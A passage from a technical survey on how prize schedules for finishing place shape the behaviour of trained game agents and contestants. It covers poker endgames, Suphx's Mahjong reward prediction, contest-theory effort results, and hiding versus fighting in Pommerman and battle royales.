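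This comparison favours the computed strategy, because the scoring uses the values that strategy was built to maximise. When Li and Huang scored both strategies with ICM's values instead, the ICM strategy did better. In a stronger test that used no table of values, they played each tournament to the end 20,000 times with each strategy. The computed strategy won $938 more on average, with a standard error of $18. That is about $214 per hand over the average of 4.4 hands before one of the three players went out.

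The advantage depended on the opponents. The computed strategy earned $1,069 more per hand than the ICM strategy against Qwen2.5 32B and $997 more against Llama 3.3 70B. These two older language models received the rules and the visible information and chose whether to jam. Both gains are averages over 120 positions that Li and Huang selected because the two strategies disagreed there, so they aren't comparable with the $214. Against a mechanical opponent that jams only with its best 10% of hands, the computed strategy earned $101 less than the ICM strategy.

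ICM is also inaccurate when a large stack threatens two short ones. The leader can jam without risking elimination, while a short player who calls may go out. In one position, the leader has 36 chips and folds, leaving a small blind with 5 chips against a big blind with 4. If the small blind jams and loses, it keeps one chip, which is worth $54,140 by the computed values but $40,090 under ICM. If it folds, ICM overvalues its position by $13,510. Both errors make folding look better than it is. Taking the computed values as correct, Li and Huang found 57 positions in which the ICM strategy usually folds at least one kind of hand that it should jam whatever the big blind does.

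These omissions matter much less when only the winner is paid. The average gain from the computed values was $22 per hand under winner-take-all, $214 with prizes of $750,000 and $250,000, and $623 with prizes of $600,000 and $400,000. The last figure is less certain because one of the strategies used to calculate it is a much rougher solution. If this carries over to trained agents, then under winner-take-all, rewarding an agent for its chips would be a good substitute for rewarding its finishing place. It would be a worse substitute as lower places receive more of the reward.

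### The last round of a Mahjong game

In Japanese Mahjong, points are a poor substitute for finishing place under any reward schedule. On Tenhou, a popular online platform, a game usually lasts 8 to 12 rounds, and only the order of the players' final totals matters.

Which players should gamble in the last round then depends on the schedule. Under winner-take-all, only the leader has anything to lose by taking risks. Under all-but-last, the top three players all have something to lose. Under the linear schedule, the players in second and third could either gain or lose reward.

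Tenhou's own schedule changes with the player's level, or *dan*. Fourth place costs a 4-dan player 90 ranking points and a 10-dan player 180. *Suphx* gives the platform's formula for a player's long-run level in its expert room:

stable rank = (5·n1 + 2·n2)/n4 − 2

where n1, n2 and n4 are the numbers of games in which the player came first, second and fourth. This is the level at which gains and losses balance, so the formula implies rewards in the ratio 5, 2, 0 and −(d + 2) for a player at level *d*.

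If we shift and rescale these rewards so that first place is worth 1 and last place 0, they become (1, 0.73, 0.55, 0) at 4 dan and (1, 0.82, 0.71, 0) at 10 dan. On the same scale, the linear schedule is (1, 0.67, 0.33, 0) and all-but-last is (1, 1, 1, 0), so these rewards move closer to all-but-last as players improve. A 4-dan player should give up a certain second place for a gamble between first and last if the chance of first exceeds 73%. For a 10-dan player, the threshold is 82%.

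### How Suphx learns to play for place

Training Suphx required a reward for each round of a game. Using the game's final result gives every round the same reward, however well the agent played it. The score for each round is more specific, but it can reward the wrong play. For example, a leader may deliberately let the third- or fourth-placed player win the last round with a low score because this secures first place.

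Their solution, which they call global reward prediction, uses a second neural network to estimate the final reward from the rounds so far. The network learned from the records of top human players. If Φk is its estimate after round *k*, the agent's reward for that round is

Φk − Φ(k−1).

The agent therefore gets a positive reward for a round that improves its expected final result, even if it lost points in that round. Over a whole game, the rewards add up to the last estimate minus the first.

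*Suphx* tests this by comparing agents that each trained on 1.5 million games, one using round scores and another using predicted final rewards. Both started from a network that imitated human players and then used reinforcement learning only to improve their discards. In a million games against three copies of a weaker imitation network, the agent trained with predicted final rewards achieved the higher stable rank. Training for final place can therefore work better than training for points when agents are evaluated by place. The experiment didn't compare different rewards for the places.

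In one example, the agent has a large lead and a good hand in the last round. The version trained on round scores makes a risky discard to try to win the round, while the version trained on predicted final rewards discards a safe tile and finishes first. In another example, the agent is in fourth place and needs more than 12,000 points to move up. A version that uses simulation to adapt its policy to its starting hand passes up an easy but low-scoring win in favour of a less likely one that scores enough. Suphx also has a fixed rule against declaring a winning hand in the last round if doing so would leave it in last place.

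Suphx then played 5,760 games in Tenhou's expert room without the simulation-based adjustment. The table compares its results with those of two earlier programs and a group of top human players in the same room.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakuuchi | 28.0% | 26.2% | 23.2% | 22.4% | 6.59 |
| NAGA | 25.6% | 27.2% | 25.9% | 21.1% | 6.64 |
| Top humans | 28.0% | 26.8% | 24.7% | 20.5% | 7.46 |
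| Suphx | 29.3% | 27.5% | 24.4% | 18.7% | 8.74 |

Suphx came first only slightly more often than Bakuuchi or the humans, and its larger advantage was in avoiding fourth place. Of the three programs, it also discarded a tile that completed an opponent's hand least often, at a rate of 10.1% compared with 11.4% for NAGA and 12.2% for Bakuuchi. The schedule can matter a lot when comparing agents. Bakuuchi won clearly more games than NAGA and would rank above it under winner-take-all, but their stable ranks are almost the same because NAGA finished last less often.

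It is hard to tell how much of this defensive style comes from the reward. Suphx first learned from people playing under Tenhou's ranking system and could have copied their caution. *Building a 3-Player Mahjong AI using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Holden, 2022) describes Meowjong, a three-player Mahjong program that also began by imitating strong Tenhou players and could have copied their caution too. However, its reinforcement learning used only the score of each round, so that stage gave it no direct reason to protect a lead, although its inputs include every player's total.

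### Long shots and dropping out

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a two-agent contest that has no fixed last round and can end at any time. In the basic version, whoever is ahead when it ends wins the only prize. Each agent pays a cost *c* per unit of time to stay in the race and may drop out for good. At every moment, each chooses between a safe action, which makes steady progress, and a risky one, whose progress varies at random.

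Liu solves for equilibria in which each agent's behaviour depends only on the gap between them. The agent that is behind always takes the risky action, however poor its average return, until the gap reaches a certain size and it drops out. If it and the leader both played safe, the gap would never change, and staying in the race would lower its payoff with no chance of winning. A lower average return on the risky action only makes it drop out sooner.

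The leader's behaviour depends on the average return of the risky action:

- If the return is no better than that of the safe action, the leader plays safe.
- If it is moderately better, the leader takes risks only when it is far enough ahead, hoping to drive the other agent out.
- If it is much better, both agents always take risks.

Liu then lets the agent behind succeed too, at a lower rate than the leader, and asks how a designer who wants the earliest possible success should divide a prize budget B. Let λ1 and λ2 be the rates at which the leader and the follower succeed. If (λ1 + λ2)·B/2 is less than *c*, winner-take-all is best. If it is greater, an almost equal split is best, with slightly more for the winner. The expression is the average income per unit of time that each agent would receive from an equal split, so comparing it with *c* shows whether the budget can cover both agents'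 costs.

For example, suppose the leader succeeds at a rate of 0.3, the follower at 0.1, and staying in costs each agent 1 per unit of time. The threshold budget is then 5. With a budget of 4, no division can keep both agents in the race indefinitely, and giving everything to the winner keeps the follower in longest. With a budget of 6, an almost equal split gives each agent about 1.2 per unit of time, so neither has a reason to leave. Winner-take-all would give the follower only 0.6, and it would drop out once it fell far enough behind.

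The division of prizes matters here even with only two agents, because the cost of staying in is on the same scale as the prizes and an agent that drops out receives neither prize. In many training environments, agents keep playing at no cost and cannot leave, so this result about prizes would not apply. The follower would still have a reason to gamble, since a small chance of winning is better than a certain loss.

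## When a bigger first prize raises effort and when it lowers it

In Liu's race, each agent lost something by staying in, and the division of the prizes determined how long both kept going. Economists use the word effort for anything burdensome that improves a contestant's rank. Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, trace the question of how to divide a fixed sum to get the most effort back to Francis Galton. In 1902 he asked how to split £100 between a first and a second prize, and he proposed a ratio of 3 to 1. Later answers conflict, with winner-take-all producing the most effort of any schedule in some models and the least in others. The models differ in how the burden grows with effort, how much luck affects the ranking and how alike the contestants are.

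### When a trained agent has a cost of effort

An agent rewarded only for its finishing place faces no penalty for effort. It doesn't get tired, so if moving faster or searching longer improves its chances, it should do as much of it as the game allows. Effort carries a penalty when the designer subtracts one from the reward, for example for the energy a simulated robot uses, for computing time, or for each token a language model writes.

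Exposure to danger counts as effort here only if it directly reduces the agent's reward, for example through a penalty for each hit it takes. An agent that leaves cover to attack may be knocked out, but if this affects only its finishing place, the attack is a gamble of the kind already discussed.

A hard time limit doesn't penalize effort either. An agent with ten seconds per move should use all ten whenever they help, under any reward schedule. If the agent has ten minutes for the whole game, time used now leaves less for later. The schedule may then affect when the agent uses its time, but gives it no reason to leave any unused.

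Once effort is penalized, rescaling the rewards no longer leaves incentives unchanged. If the designer doubles every prize but not the energy penalty, agents have reason to work harder. The comparisons below therefore keep the total reward at 1.

### Identical agents and no luck

Suppose that *n* identical agents each choose an effort *x*, pay a cost c(x), and finish exactly in order of effort, with nothing for last place. For the same reason as in the gambling model, they can't all settle on the same level, so in equilibrium they choose their efforts at random. Let F(x) be the probability that a given rival exerts *x* or less. The agent's expected reward is then g(F(x)), where *g* is the same function as before. An agent that exerts no effort finishes last, earns nothing and pays nothing. Every other effort that agents use must be equally good, so

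c(x) = g(F(x)).

The average reward is 1/n, so the average cost of effort must also be 1/n, and the agents' total cost equals the total reward. This holds for every schedule that gives last place nothing. If cost is proportional to effort, all these schedules produce the same average effort.

The result changes if costs are convex, meaning that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. With a cost of x², an agent that always exerts 0.5 incurs a cost of 0.25. An agent that alternates between 0 and 0.71 incurs the same average cost, but its average effort is only 0.35. A more unequal schedule makes effort more uneven, just as it spread out performance in the gambling model, so agents exert less effort on average for the same cost. Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) prove in *Turning Up the Heat* that with identical contestants and convex costs, a more unequal schedule always lowers average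 effort.

With four agents and a cost of x², the equilibrium effort is √g(U), with U again drawn evenly from between 0 and 1.

| | Winner-take-all | Linear | All-but-last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | U^1.5 | √(U/2) | √((1 − (1 − U)³)/3) |
| Average effort | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Highest possible effort | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Chance of effort below 0.1 | 22% | 2% | 1% |
| Expected best of four | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

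The first average is 0.40 because the average of U^1.5 is 1/2.5. No schedule can raise average effort above 0.5, which agents would reach only if they all exerted exactly 0.5 in every game. All-but-last comes close to that limit. Under winner-take-all, an agent does almost nothing in about a fifth of games and occasionally exerts effort worth nearly the whole prize. To raise average effort from 0.40 to 0.49 while still rewarding only the winner, the designer would have to increase the prize by 47%. However, winner-take-all produces the highest expected best effort, just as it produced the highest expected best performance.

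In *Turning up the heat*, a talk on the same work, Strack (2017) describes a stronger result in which more competition also makes effort worse under second-order stochastic dominance. A designer who dislikes variation in effort therefore has a further reason to prefer the less unequal schedule.

If costs are concave, so that each extra unit of effort adds less cost than the last, the order reverses. Kim and colleagues state both halves of the theorem. When the cost of effort x is √x, average effort is 0.14 under winner-take-all, 0.08 under linear rewards and 0.07 under all-but-last. A task that is hard to prepare for but easy to carry out might have costs like this.

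Whether a cost is convex can depend on what the designer counts as effort. Suppose a language-model agent incurs a fixed penalty per token, and its answer quality grows with the square root of the number of tokens. The cost is then linear in tokens but convex in quality. If agents are ranked by answer quality, the average number of tokens is the same under all three schedules, but average quality is highest under all-but-last.

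Adding agents also lowers average effort in this model. With a single prize of 1, average effort is 0.67 for two agents, 0.40 for four and 0.18 for ten, although total effort rises. Fang, Noe and Strack find that merging contests also lowers average effort, even when the number of prizes grows in proportion to the number of agents. For example, average effort falls from 0.40 to 0.36 when two four-agent games, each with one prize of 1, are merged into an eight-agent game with two prizes of 1. This is a reason to prefer several small games to one large one if the goal is high average effort.

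In *Creativity Under Fire*, Gross (2018) studied people competing in logo-design contests and found that more intense competition led designers to try original ideas, but that heavy competition made them stop putting in effort altogether. This supports the idea that competition can discourage contestants, but it doesn't test the theorem, because the study examined how strong the competition was rather than how the prizes were divided.

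If luck plays no part in who wins, self-play might not settle on this equilibrium. As with gambling, agents could keep outdoing each other, in this case until effort cancels out nearly the whole prize and doing nothing is better. Then a tiny effort would win again. Average effort over such a cycle could differ from the averages in the table.

### Agents that differ in ability

In Moldovanu and Sela's model, contestants differ in ability, and each knows only their own. Higher ability lowers the cost of every unit of effort. Moldovanu and Sela prove that giving the whole prize to the winner maximises expected total effort if costs are linear or concave in effort, whatever the distribution of abilities. If costs are convex, several prizes may be better, depending on the distribution and the number of contestants. Several prizes may still be better even if the designer can keep out weak contestants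 with an entry fee or a minimum effort.

They explain the result by considering who is likely to win each prize. A larger first prize makes everyone work harder, especially the strongest contestants. A larger second prize encourages weak and middling contestants, who have a better chance of winning it than of winning the first. But it makes the strongest contestants work less, because they now lose less by coming second.

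Goel (2022), in *Optimal grading contests*, gives a formula for average effort that allows a simple example. Four agents each have a cost per unit of effort, drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. The formula then reduces to

average effort = R1 − R4.

The second and third prizes have no effect on the average, because what they add to some agents' effort they remove from others'. The efforts of individual agents are very different:

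| Cost per unit of effort | Winner-take-all | Linear | All-but-last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (strong) | 4.78 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (median) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 (weak) | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Average over all agents | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Average effort is three times as high under winner-take-all as under all-but-last, but about 60% of agents work less under winner-take-all. The strongest tenth of agents provide 57% of all the effort. A designer who wants every agent to keep trying might reasonably choose a schedule that produces less effort on average.

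Goel also shows that effort does not always rise as the schedule becomes more unequal, even though winner-take-all is best. Suppose that strong agents are more common, so that 63% of agents have a cost below 0.5 (the exact distribution is F(θ) = θ^(2/3), where θ is the cost). Average effort becomes

3.2·R1 − 1.6·R2 − 0.4·R3 − 1.2·R4.

Rewards of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) then give an average effort of 0.8, while the less unequal (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0) give 1.1. So when the first prize can't be raised any further, giving the rest of the reward to second place does not always produce the most effort. Goel finds that when weak agents are more common, raising a middle prize while leaving the others unchanged increases average effort.

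Differences in ability don't necessarily reduce effort. In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) argue that the discouragement effect has no robust theoretical basis, at least in contests where everyone acts once. This effect is the often-assumed tendency of unequal contestants to give up, the weak because they can't win and the strong because they don't need to try. The theorem of Fang, Noe and Strack concerns a different kind of discouragement, which the prizes cause among identical contestants.

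### From identical agents to a mixed population

All-but-last is better under the theorem for identical agents, while winner-take-all is better under the theorem for private abilities. To see how both results can hold, we can give each agent one of two abilities and vary the share of strong agents. Effort *x* lowers a weak agent's payoff by x² and a strong agent's by x²/4. Each agent knows its own ability and the share of strong agents, but not which rivals are strong.

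In equilibrium, weak agents choose efforts in a lower range and strong agents in the range above it. If *q* is the share of weak agents, a weak agent at the top of its range beats each rival with probability *q* and expects a reward of g(q), all of which it spends on effort. A strong agent could exert the same effort for a quarter of the cost. It can therefore always keep three-quarters of g(q) for itself, and it will not work so hard that it ends up with less. Adding up the efforts over both ranges gives these averages:

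| Share of strong agents | Winner-take-all | Linear | All-but-last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

All-but-last is the best of the three schemes when the agents are all weak or all strong, and winner-take-all is best when the population is evenly mixed. In the mixed population, all-but-last lets a strong agent keep 0.22 of the reward by outdoing only the weak agents, since that is usually enough to avoid last place. Under winner-take-all it can keep only 0.09 that way, because it will probably face at least one strong rival and must beat that rival too.

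Winner-take-all wastes effort by making it uneven, but it also keeps strong agents from coasting. If costs are linear, uneven effort wastes nothing and only coasting matters. Winner-take-all is then the best of the three schedules at every mixture, except that all three tie when the agents are all the same. The proportions at which the order changes in the table depend on the cost function and on how much stronger the strong agents are, so 50% is not a general threshold.

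### When luck affects the ranking

In the models so far, the agent that exerts the most effort always finishes first. In *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018), a contestant's result is its effort plus independent luck. Contestants are identical and costs are convex, as they are when Fang, Noe and Strack favour all-but-last, but Drugov and Ryvkin find that winner-take-all is often best.

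When luck affects results enough, agents don't need to randomise their effort. In equilibrium, they all exert the same effort under any prize schedule, so luck alone decides the order of their results. The schedules differ only in how much an agent gains from a little more effort. A little more effort improves an agent's place only if a rival's result is just above its own, so prizes raise effort most where results are close together.

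The answer depends on the hazard rate of the luck,

f(x)/(1 − F(x)),

where F now describes luck and *f* is its density. Among all the cases in which luck reaches at least *x*, the hazard rate measures how concentrated they are at *x* itself. If it rises with *x*, very good luck soon runs out and the top results are close together. If it falls, the distribution has a heavy tail, and the luckiest result is often far ahead of the rest. Drugov and Ryvkin prove three results about average effort for a fixed total reward:

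- If the hazard rate rises, winner-take-all is best.
- If it falls, all-but-last is best.
- If it is constant, as it is only for the exponential distribution, every schedule that gives last place nothing is equally good.

Their equilibrium equation gives the following efforts for four agents with a cost of x². The Gumbel distribution has a light tail, and this Pareto distribution, with density 1/x² above 1, has a very heavy one.

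| Distribution of luck | Winner-take-all | Linear | All-but-last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.094 | 0.063 | 0.045 |
| Exponential | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Pareto | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.100 |

The rows aren't comparable because the amount of luck differs between them. Within the first and last rows, the choice of schedule changes effort about twofold, much more than in the game without luck.

The best schedule in this model pays the same amount to some number of top places and nothing to the others. If the hazard rate first rises and then falls, the best number can lie in between. For one such distribution with ten contestants, equal prizes for the top three are best. For another with a heavier tail, paying the top four and paying the top five are equally good. The best number of prizes never falls as contestants are added. If luck is symmetric, so that good and bad luck of the same size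 are equally likely, the designer should pay fewer than half the places, which means winner-take-all when there are four agents.

A designer could roughly check whether luck has a heavy tail by playing many games between copies of an agent with fixed behaviour and recording the gaps between their final scores. With exponential luck, the average gap between first and second is twice the gap between second and third, and three times the gap between third and fourth. If the gap between first and second is larger than that relative to the others, the luck probably has a heavy tail. The check assumes that luck adds to each agent's score independently, which is often untrue when agents interfere with each other.

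The theorem also requires enough luck for an equilibrium with equal efforts to exist. A game in which the better-prepared agent nearly always wins is closer to the model without luck, where all-but-last is best for identical agents with convex costs. Adding luck to such a game could therefore reverse the advice, even if the agents and their costs stay the same. Agents can sometimes also choose the distribution of their own luck, as in the gambling model. Winner-take-all would then change the distribution that the choice of schedule depends on.

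### Choosing entrants and competing for them

Designers often decide who takes part as well as what each place receives. In *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) again assume that abilities are private, but let the designer admit only the strongest contestants. Those admitted know that their rivals were selected in the same way. With linear costs, winner-take-all would maximize total effort if there were no selection, but with selection, total effort is highest when everyone admitted except the last-placed contestant receives the same prize.

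Their argument starts with a fixed number of equal prizes, for which the best group has exactly one more contestant than there are prizes. If everyone won a prize, nobody would have a reason to try. Admitting a second contestant without a prize would lower everyone's chance of winning, and they would exert less effort. The best group size depends on the distribution of abilities but never exceeds about 32% of a large field. If the designer wants the highest single effort instead, it is best to admit two contestants and pay only the winner.

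This matters for training on a league of saved policies. If the designer ranks the policies and has only the strongest few play each other, the argument for winner-take-all based on private abilities may no longer apply. But the theorem assumes that the designer can rank abilities correctly, and ratings from a limited number of games contain errors.

When contestants can choose between contests, results from two models with linear costs suggest that designers who want effort need not offer more generous lower prizes to attract them. *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for identical contestants, a contest that maximises effort on its own remains an equilibrium choice when designers compete. *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds a stronger result for contestants with private abilities. If a designer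 values total effort, the highest effort or the effort of the top few, winner-take-all is at least as good as any other schedule, whatever rival designers do. If a designer instead wants as many sufficiently skilled contestants as possible, equal prizes for some number of top places are best.

The first of these papers also describes earlier work by Stouras and colleagues in which competing designers offer several prizes, because they want the best submission and its quality responds strongly to effort. None of this applies to ordinary self-play, where the designer assigns agents to games, but it could apply to a market where independently owned agents choose which tasks to attempt.

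### Which assumptions fit trained agents

The table lists the schedule that gives the highest average effort, or the highest total effort where the designer also chooses the number of entrants. The total reward is fixed in every row.

| Assumption | Best schedule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Effort costs nothing up to a fixed limit | No clear difference | Agents use all the effort available |
| Identical agents, no luck, linear cost | Any that gives last place nothing | Average cost always equals average reward |
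| Identical agents, no luck, convex cost | All-but-last | Effort is steadier, and steady effort is cheaper |
| Identical agents, no luck, concave cost | Winner-take-all | Occasional large efforts are cheaper |
| Identical agents, enough luck, rising hazard rate | Winner-take-all | The top results are close together |
| Identical agents, enough luck, falling hazard rate | All-but-last | The top results are far apart |
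| Private abilities, linear or concave cost | Winner-take-all | Strong agents can't coast |
| Private abilities, convex cost | Depends on the mix of abilities | Less coasting, but more uneven effort |
| Only the strongest admitted, linear cost | Equal pay for all admitted but the last | More agents without a prize would lower effort |
| Rival designers who value effort, private abilities, linear cost | Winner-take-all | It is at least as good whatever the rivals offer |

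The rows for identical agents are the starting point for self-play in which the current policy fills every seat. In Tron, for example, the four copies have the same network and equivalent starting positions. If the designer added an energy penalty, which of these rows applies would depend on how steeply the penalty rises and how much chance affects the order in which the agents crash.

Copies of one policy can still have different abilities within a game. In Mahjong or Big 2, each player sees only its own hand, and a player with a good hand needs less effort to finish high. If thinking time were penalized, each deal would resemble a contest with private abilities, even between four identical networks. The same is true of any game that gives players unequal starting resources and hides each player's resources from the others.

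The rows for private abilities best describe a population of different policies, such as a pool of old and new checkpoints, that meet at random without knowing whom they face. These theorems don't cover agents that can recognise their opponents, because abilities are then no longer private. The pool may also change during training, from a few strong policies among many weak ones to almost all strong ones. With convex costs, the best schedule could change over that period from all-but-last to winner-take-all and back again.

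## Hiding and fighting when the last survivor wins

In the models of effort, an agent improves its finishing place by working harder. In an elimination game, it can also improve its place by avoiding its rivals while they eliminate each other. Tron and Pommerman are elimination games, because the order of elimination determines the ranking. So are battle royales, which *Survival of the Fittest in PlayerUnknown BattleGround* (2019) describes as last-man-standing matches with up to 100 players.

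Agents trained in games where the last survivor wins often hide or avoid each other. The reward schedule is one possible cause, but discounting and the difficulty of learning to attack can produce the same behaviour.

### What an attack is worth

Suppose *m* agents remain and each is equally likely to be eliminated next, so each survives the next elimination with probability (m − 1)/m. If one agent attacks another and they fight until one is eliminated, the attacker survives only if it wins. If the survivors are equally matched again afterwards, the attack is worthwhile only if the chance of winning exceeds (m − 1)/m, which is 50% with two agents, 75% with four and 99% with 100.

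Under winner-take-all with four agents, for example, winning the fight raises the attacker's chance of finishing first from 1/4 to 1/3, and losing reduces it to zero. The two bystanders' chances rise to 1/3 whoever wins. In a poker tournament, the threshold under winner-take-all was only 50%, because the winner of a bet takes the loser's chips, whereas the winner of a fight here takes nothing.

The threshold is also 75% under the linear and all-but-last schedules. It depends only on the chance of surviving the next elimination, so rewarding lower places does not by itself make equally matched agents more cautious. The schedule matters when a plan changes which later place an agent can expect. An agent that hides well but fights badly will often reach the last two and then lose. Winner-take-all gives it nothing, while the linear schedule gives it two-thirds of the first-place reward. Rewarding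 lower places can therefore strengthen the motive to outlast others.

Attacking can also expose an agent to third parties or reduce its health. If winning the fight leaves the attacker with a 1/4 chance of finishing first instead of 1/3, even a certain victory gains it nothing under winner-take-all.

### When discounting matters more than the schedule

If a learning rule discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty of 1 for losing counts as 0.61 at step 50 and 0.02 at step 400. A win at step 800, the time limit in Pommerman, counts as about 0.0003.

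Suppose an agent in a four-player game can either attack or hide. If it attacks, it wins at step 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise goes out first at step 50. If it hides, it wins at step 800 with probability 0.2 and otherwise finishes second at step 400. Each agent receives its reward when it goes out or wins.

| Rewards from first to last | Attack | Hide | Attack, discounted | Hide, discounted |
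|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.146 | 0.0001 |
| Winner-take-all: 1, −1, −1, −1 | −0.20 | −0.60 | −0.217 | −0.014 |
| Linear: 1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 0 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.073 | 0.005 |
| Linear: 0, −1/6, −1/3, −1/2 | −0.30 | −0.13 | −0.182 | −0.002 |

Without discounting, the versions of each schedule with and without negative rewards are equivalent. Attacking is better under winner-take-all, and hiding is better under the linear schedule. With discounting, the better strategy depends instead on whether there are negative rewards. Under both schedules, hiding is better with negative rewards because it postpones a likely loss until it hardly counts, while attacking is better without them because the rewards for hiding arrive too late.

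This could mislead a researcher who compared winner-take-all rewards of +1 and −1 with a linear schedule that has no negative rewards. In this example, the linear schedule would produce more attacks with discounting but fewer without it.

A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the problem. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) used 0.999 for Pommerman, and with that value the better plan in every row is the same as without discounting. Delivering all rewards at the same fixed step, however early an agent is eliminated, also makes the two versions of each schedule equivalent again. But with a discount factor of 0.99 and a delay of 800 steps, the opening moves receive almost no signal.

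### Why early Pommerman agents hid

The four agents in Pommerman start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board, behind walls. An agent can break wooden walls or eliminate a rival only with a bomb. The bomb explodes ten steps after the agent lays it and can also kill that agent. Kartal and colleagues calculated that on a typical starting board, an agent that lays a bomb and then moves at random kills itself about 40% of the time. At that rate, it has an 8% chance of surviving five bombs. In a worst-case corridor, only one of nearly two million move sequences is safe.

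An untrained agent therefore mostly experiences bombs as a cause of losing. When Resnick and colleagues introduced the game, they warned that agents can get stuck never using bombs. They tried Proximal Policy Optimization and Deep Q-Learning, a method that estimates the value of each action. Neither learned to play successfully against the standard scripted agent without extra rewards for intermediate progress and a very large batch of experience for each update.

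*Automated Gaming Pommerman* (Singh, Dhull and colleagues, 2019), a student project, describes an agent that learned to hide. It was trained with Deep Q-Learning and tested against three scripted agents. It looked for a corner between two walls and waited for the others to eliminate themselves, rather than laying bombs. It lost all of its roughly five test games. Another agent, which also learned from demonstrations, did lay bombs and usually finished second, but it received −1 in four of five games and 0 in the other. The win/loss reward barely distinguished the two agents, whereas a graded schedule would have favoured the second agent. With so few games, the results are weak evidence of how strong either agent was.

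An agent can also win by waiting. Kartal and colleagues note that agents in Pommerman quite often win because their opponents blow themselves up. The learning rule then reinforces whatever the winner was doing, even if it did not contribute to the win. Hiding may be a good strategy against careless opponents, but an agent that relies on it will struggle once its opponents handle bombs safely.

In *Backplay*, Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018) show that an agent can learn to fight when only winning is rewarded. They trained one agent against three copies of the program that had won the first free-for-all competition with 22 wins in 35 matches. The learner received +1 for winning and −1 for anything else, including reaching the 800-step limit. Standard training began each game from the normal start, while Backplay began games partway through a recorded game, at first no more than about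 32 steps from its end. The starting point then moved back in stages until the agent played whole games.

Across five training runs per method, agents given standard training learned nothing significant, while those trained with Backplay soundly beat the competition winner. Starting from random points in the recorded game, instead of moving the starting point gradually backwards, also failed. Adding a reward of 0.1 for each item collected did not make either failed method work. After training on 100 maps, the Backplay agent won 416 of 1,000 games on ten new ones. Its win rates on individual maps range from 18% to 85% and average 53%, which matches the overall figure only if some maps were used for more games than others.

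All three methods rewarded only winning, so the reward schedule cannot explain why one succeeded and the others failed. Starting near the end of the game makes a chance win more likely and shortens the delay before the reward, but the experiment does not separate these two advantages. The opponents never changed, so the experiment also cannot show whether self-play agents would keep fighting once all of them had learned to survive.

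### A battle royale with two agents

In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) trained agents in a small battle royale. Agents carry a short-range weapon and can collect items that restore health. A safe zone shrinks until it disappears, and any agent outside it steadily loses health. Fanti calls one set of experiments free-for-all, but it has only two agents, so all ways of rewarding finishing place are equivalent. Fanti varied the reward for staying alive, the reward for killing and the rule for ending the game.

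In the first version, an agent received 1 point for each step it survived, and the game continued until both agents were dead. Agents did not seek each other out but usually attacked when they met. In the next two versions, the game ended as soon as one agent died, and that agent lost a point. Agents learned not to attack an opponent within reach, and killings almost disappeared. Fanti calls these agents "pacifist".

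The rewards explain this well, because killing the opponent ended the game and stopped the killer from receiving 1 point per step. The two agents' totals differed by only about a point, so each gained much more from a long game than from winning. These rewards were far from constant-sum, so the result is little evidence about competition for a fixed prize.

A fourth version added 100 points for a kill and subtracted 100 for dying, but kills stayed close to zero even after 10 million training steps. With Fanti's discount factor of 0.99, an even fight is worth about 0 on average, while each agent can expect about 45 points if they avoid each other for 100 steps until one dies outside the zone. A large reward for killing may therefore have little effect if agents can also earn a lot by avoiding each other.

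### Remedies and their side effects

**Rewards for eliminations.** Suppose four equally matched agents compete for a winner's prize of 1, and each elimination earns one of the survivors a bonus. Without a bonus, an attacker needs a 75% chance of winning the first fight to break even. A bonus of 0.25 lowers this to 58%, and a bonus of 1 lowers it to 50%. With a bonus of 1, each remaining agent expects a total of 1 from the rest of the game, however many are left. The winner of a fight collects 1 and still expects another 1, while the loser gets nothing, so a fight with a 50% chance of winning leaves an agent's expected total at 1.

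With a bonus for each elimination, however, the agent no longer simply tries to finish first. If the bonus is 1 and winning also earns 1, an agent that eliminates two rivals and finishes second earns 2, while one that wins without eliminating anyone earns 1. Agents may also chase the weakest rival or try to land the last blow on one that another agent has injured. If agents can die by accident, with no bonus for anyone, the rewards are also not constant-sum.

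In the snake game of *Battlesnake Challenge* (2020), the last survivor receives 1, a snake that dies receives −1, and each turn survived earns 0.002. The small reward is meant to encourage snakes to move and grow. Without discounting, surviving 500 extra turns earns as much as winning, so a snake may have reason to prolong a game that it could finish. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) describes a training run that collapsed after about 1.6 million steps because both sides retreated and collected rewards without fighting. The fix was to stop instructing the learning squad to retreat when its opponents also tended to retreat.

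A shrinking safe area makes hiding harder without changing the rewards. Pommerman's organisers planned to use collapsing walls if a competition match and its replay both ended in a tie. But agents can still wait for most of the game and fight only when space runs out, and an agent may survive because the area happens to shrink towards its position. Agents may also learn to move better than they learn to fight. Fanti's agents learned to follow the safe area and collect health items, but most hardly fought.

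**Time-out rules.** *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026), which describes a simulator for team battles, notes that a reward of −1 for losing often makes agents too cautious. If a battle in the simulator reaches the time limit, the team with the higher average health wins. If health is equal, the learning team loses, a rule meant to discourage evasion. However, a team with a small lead in health still has a reason to run away until time is up.

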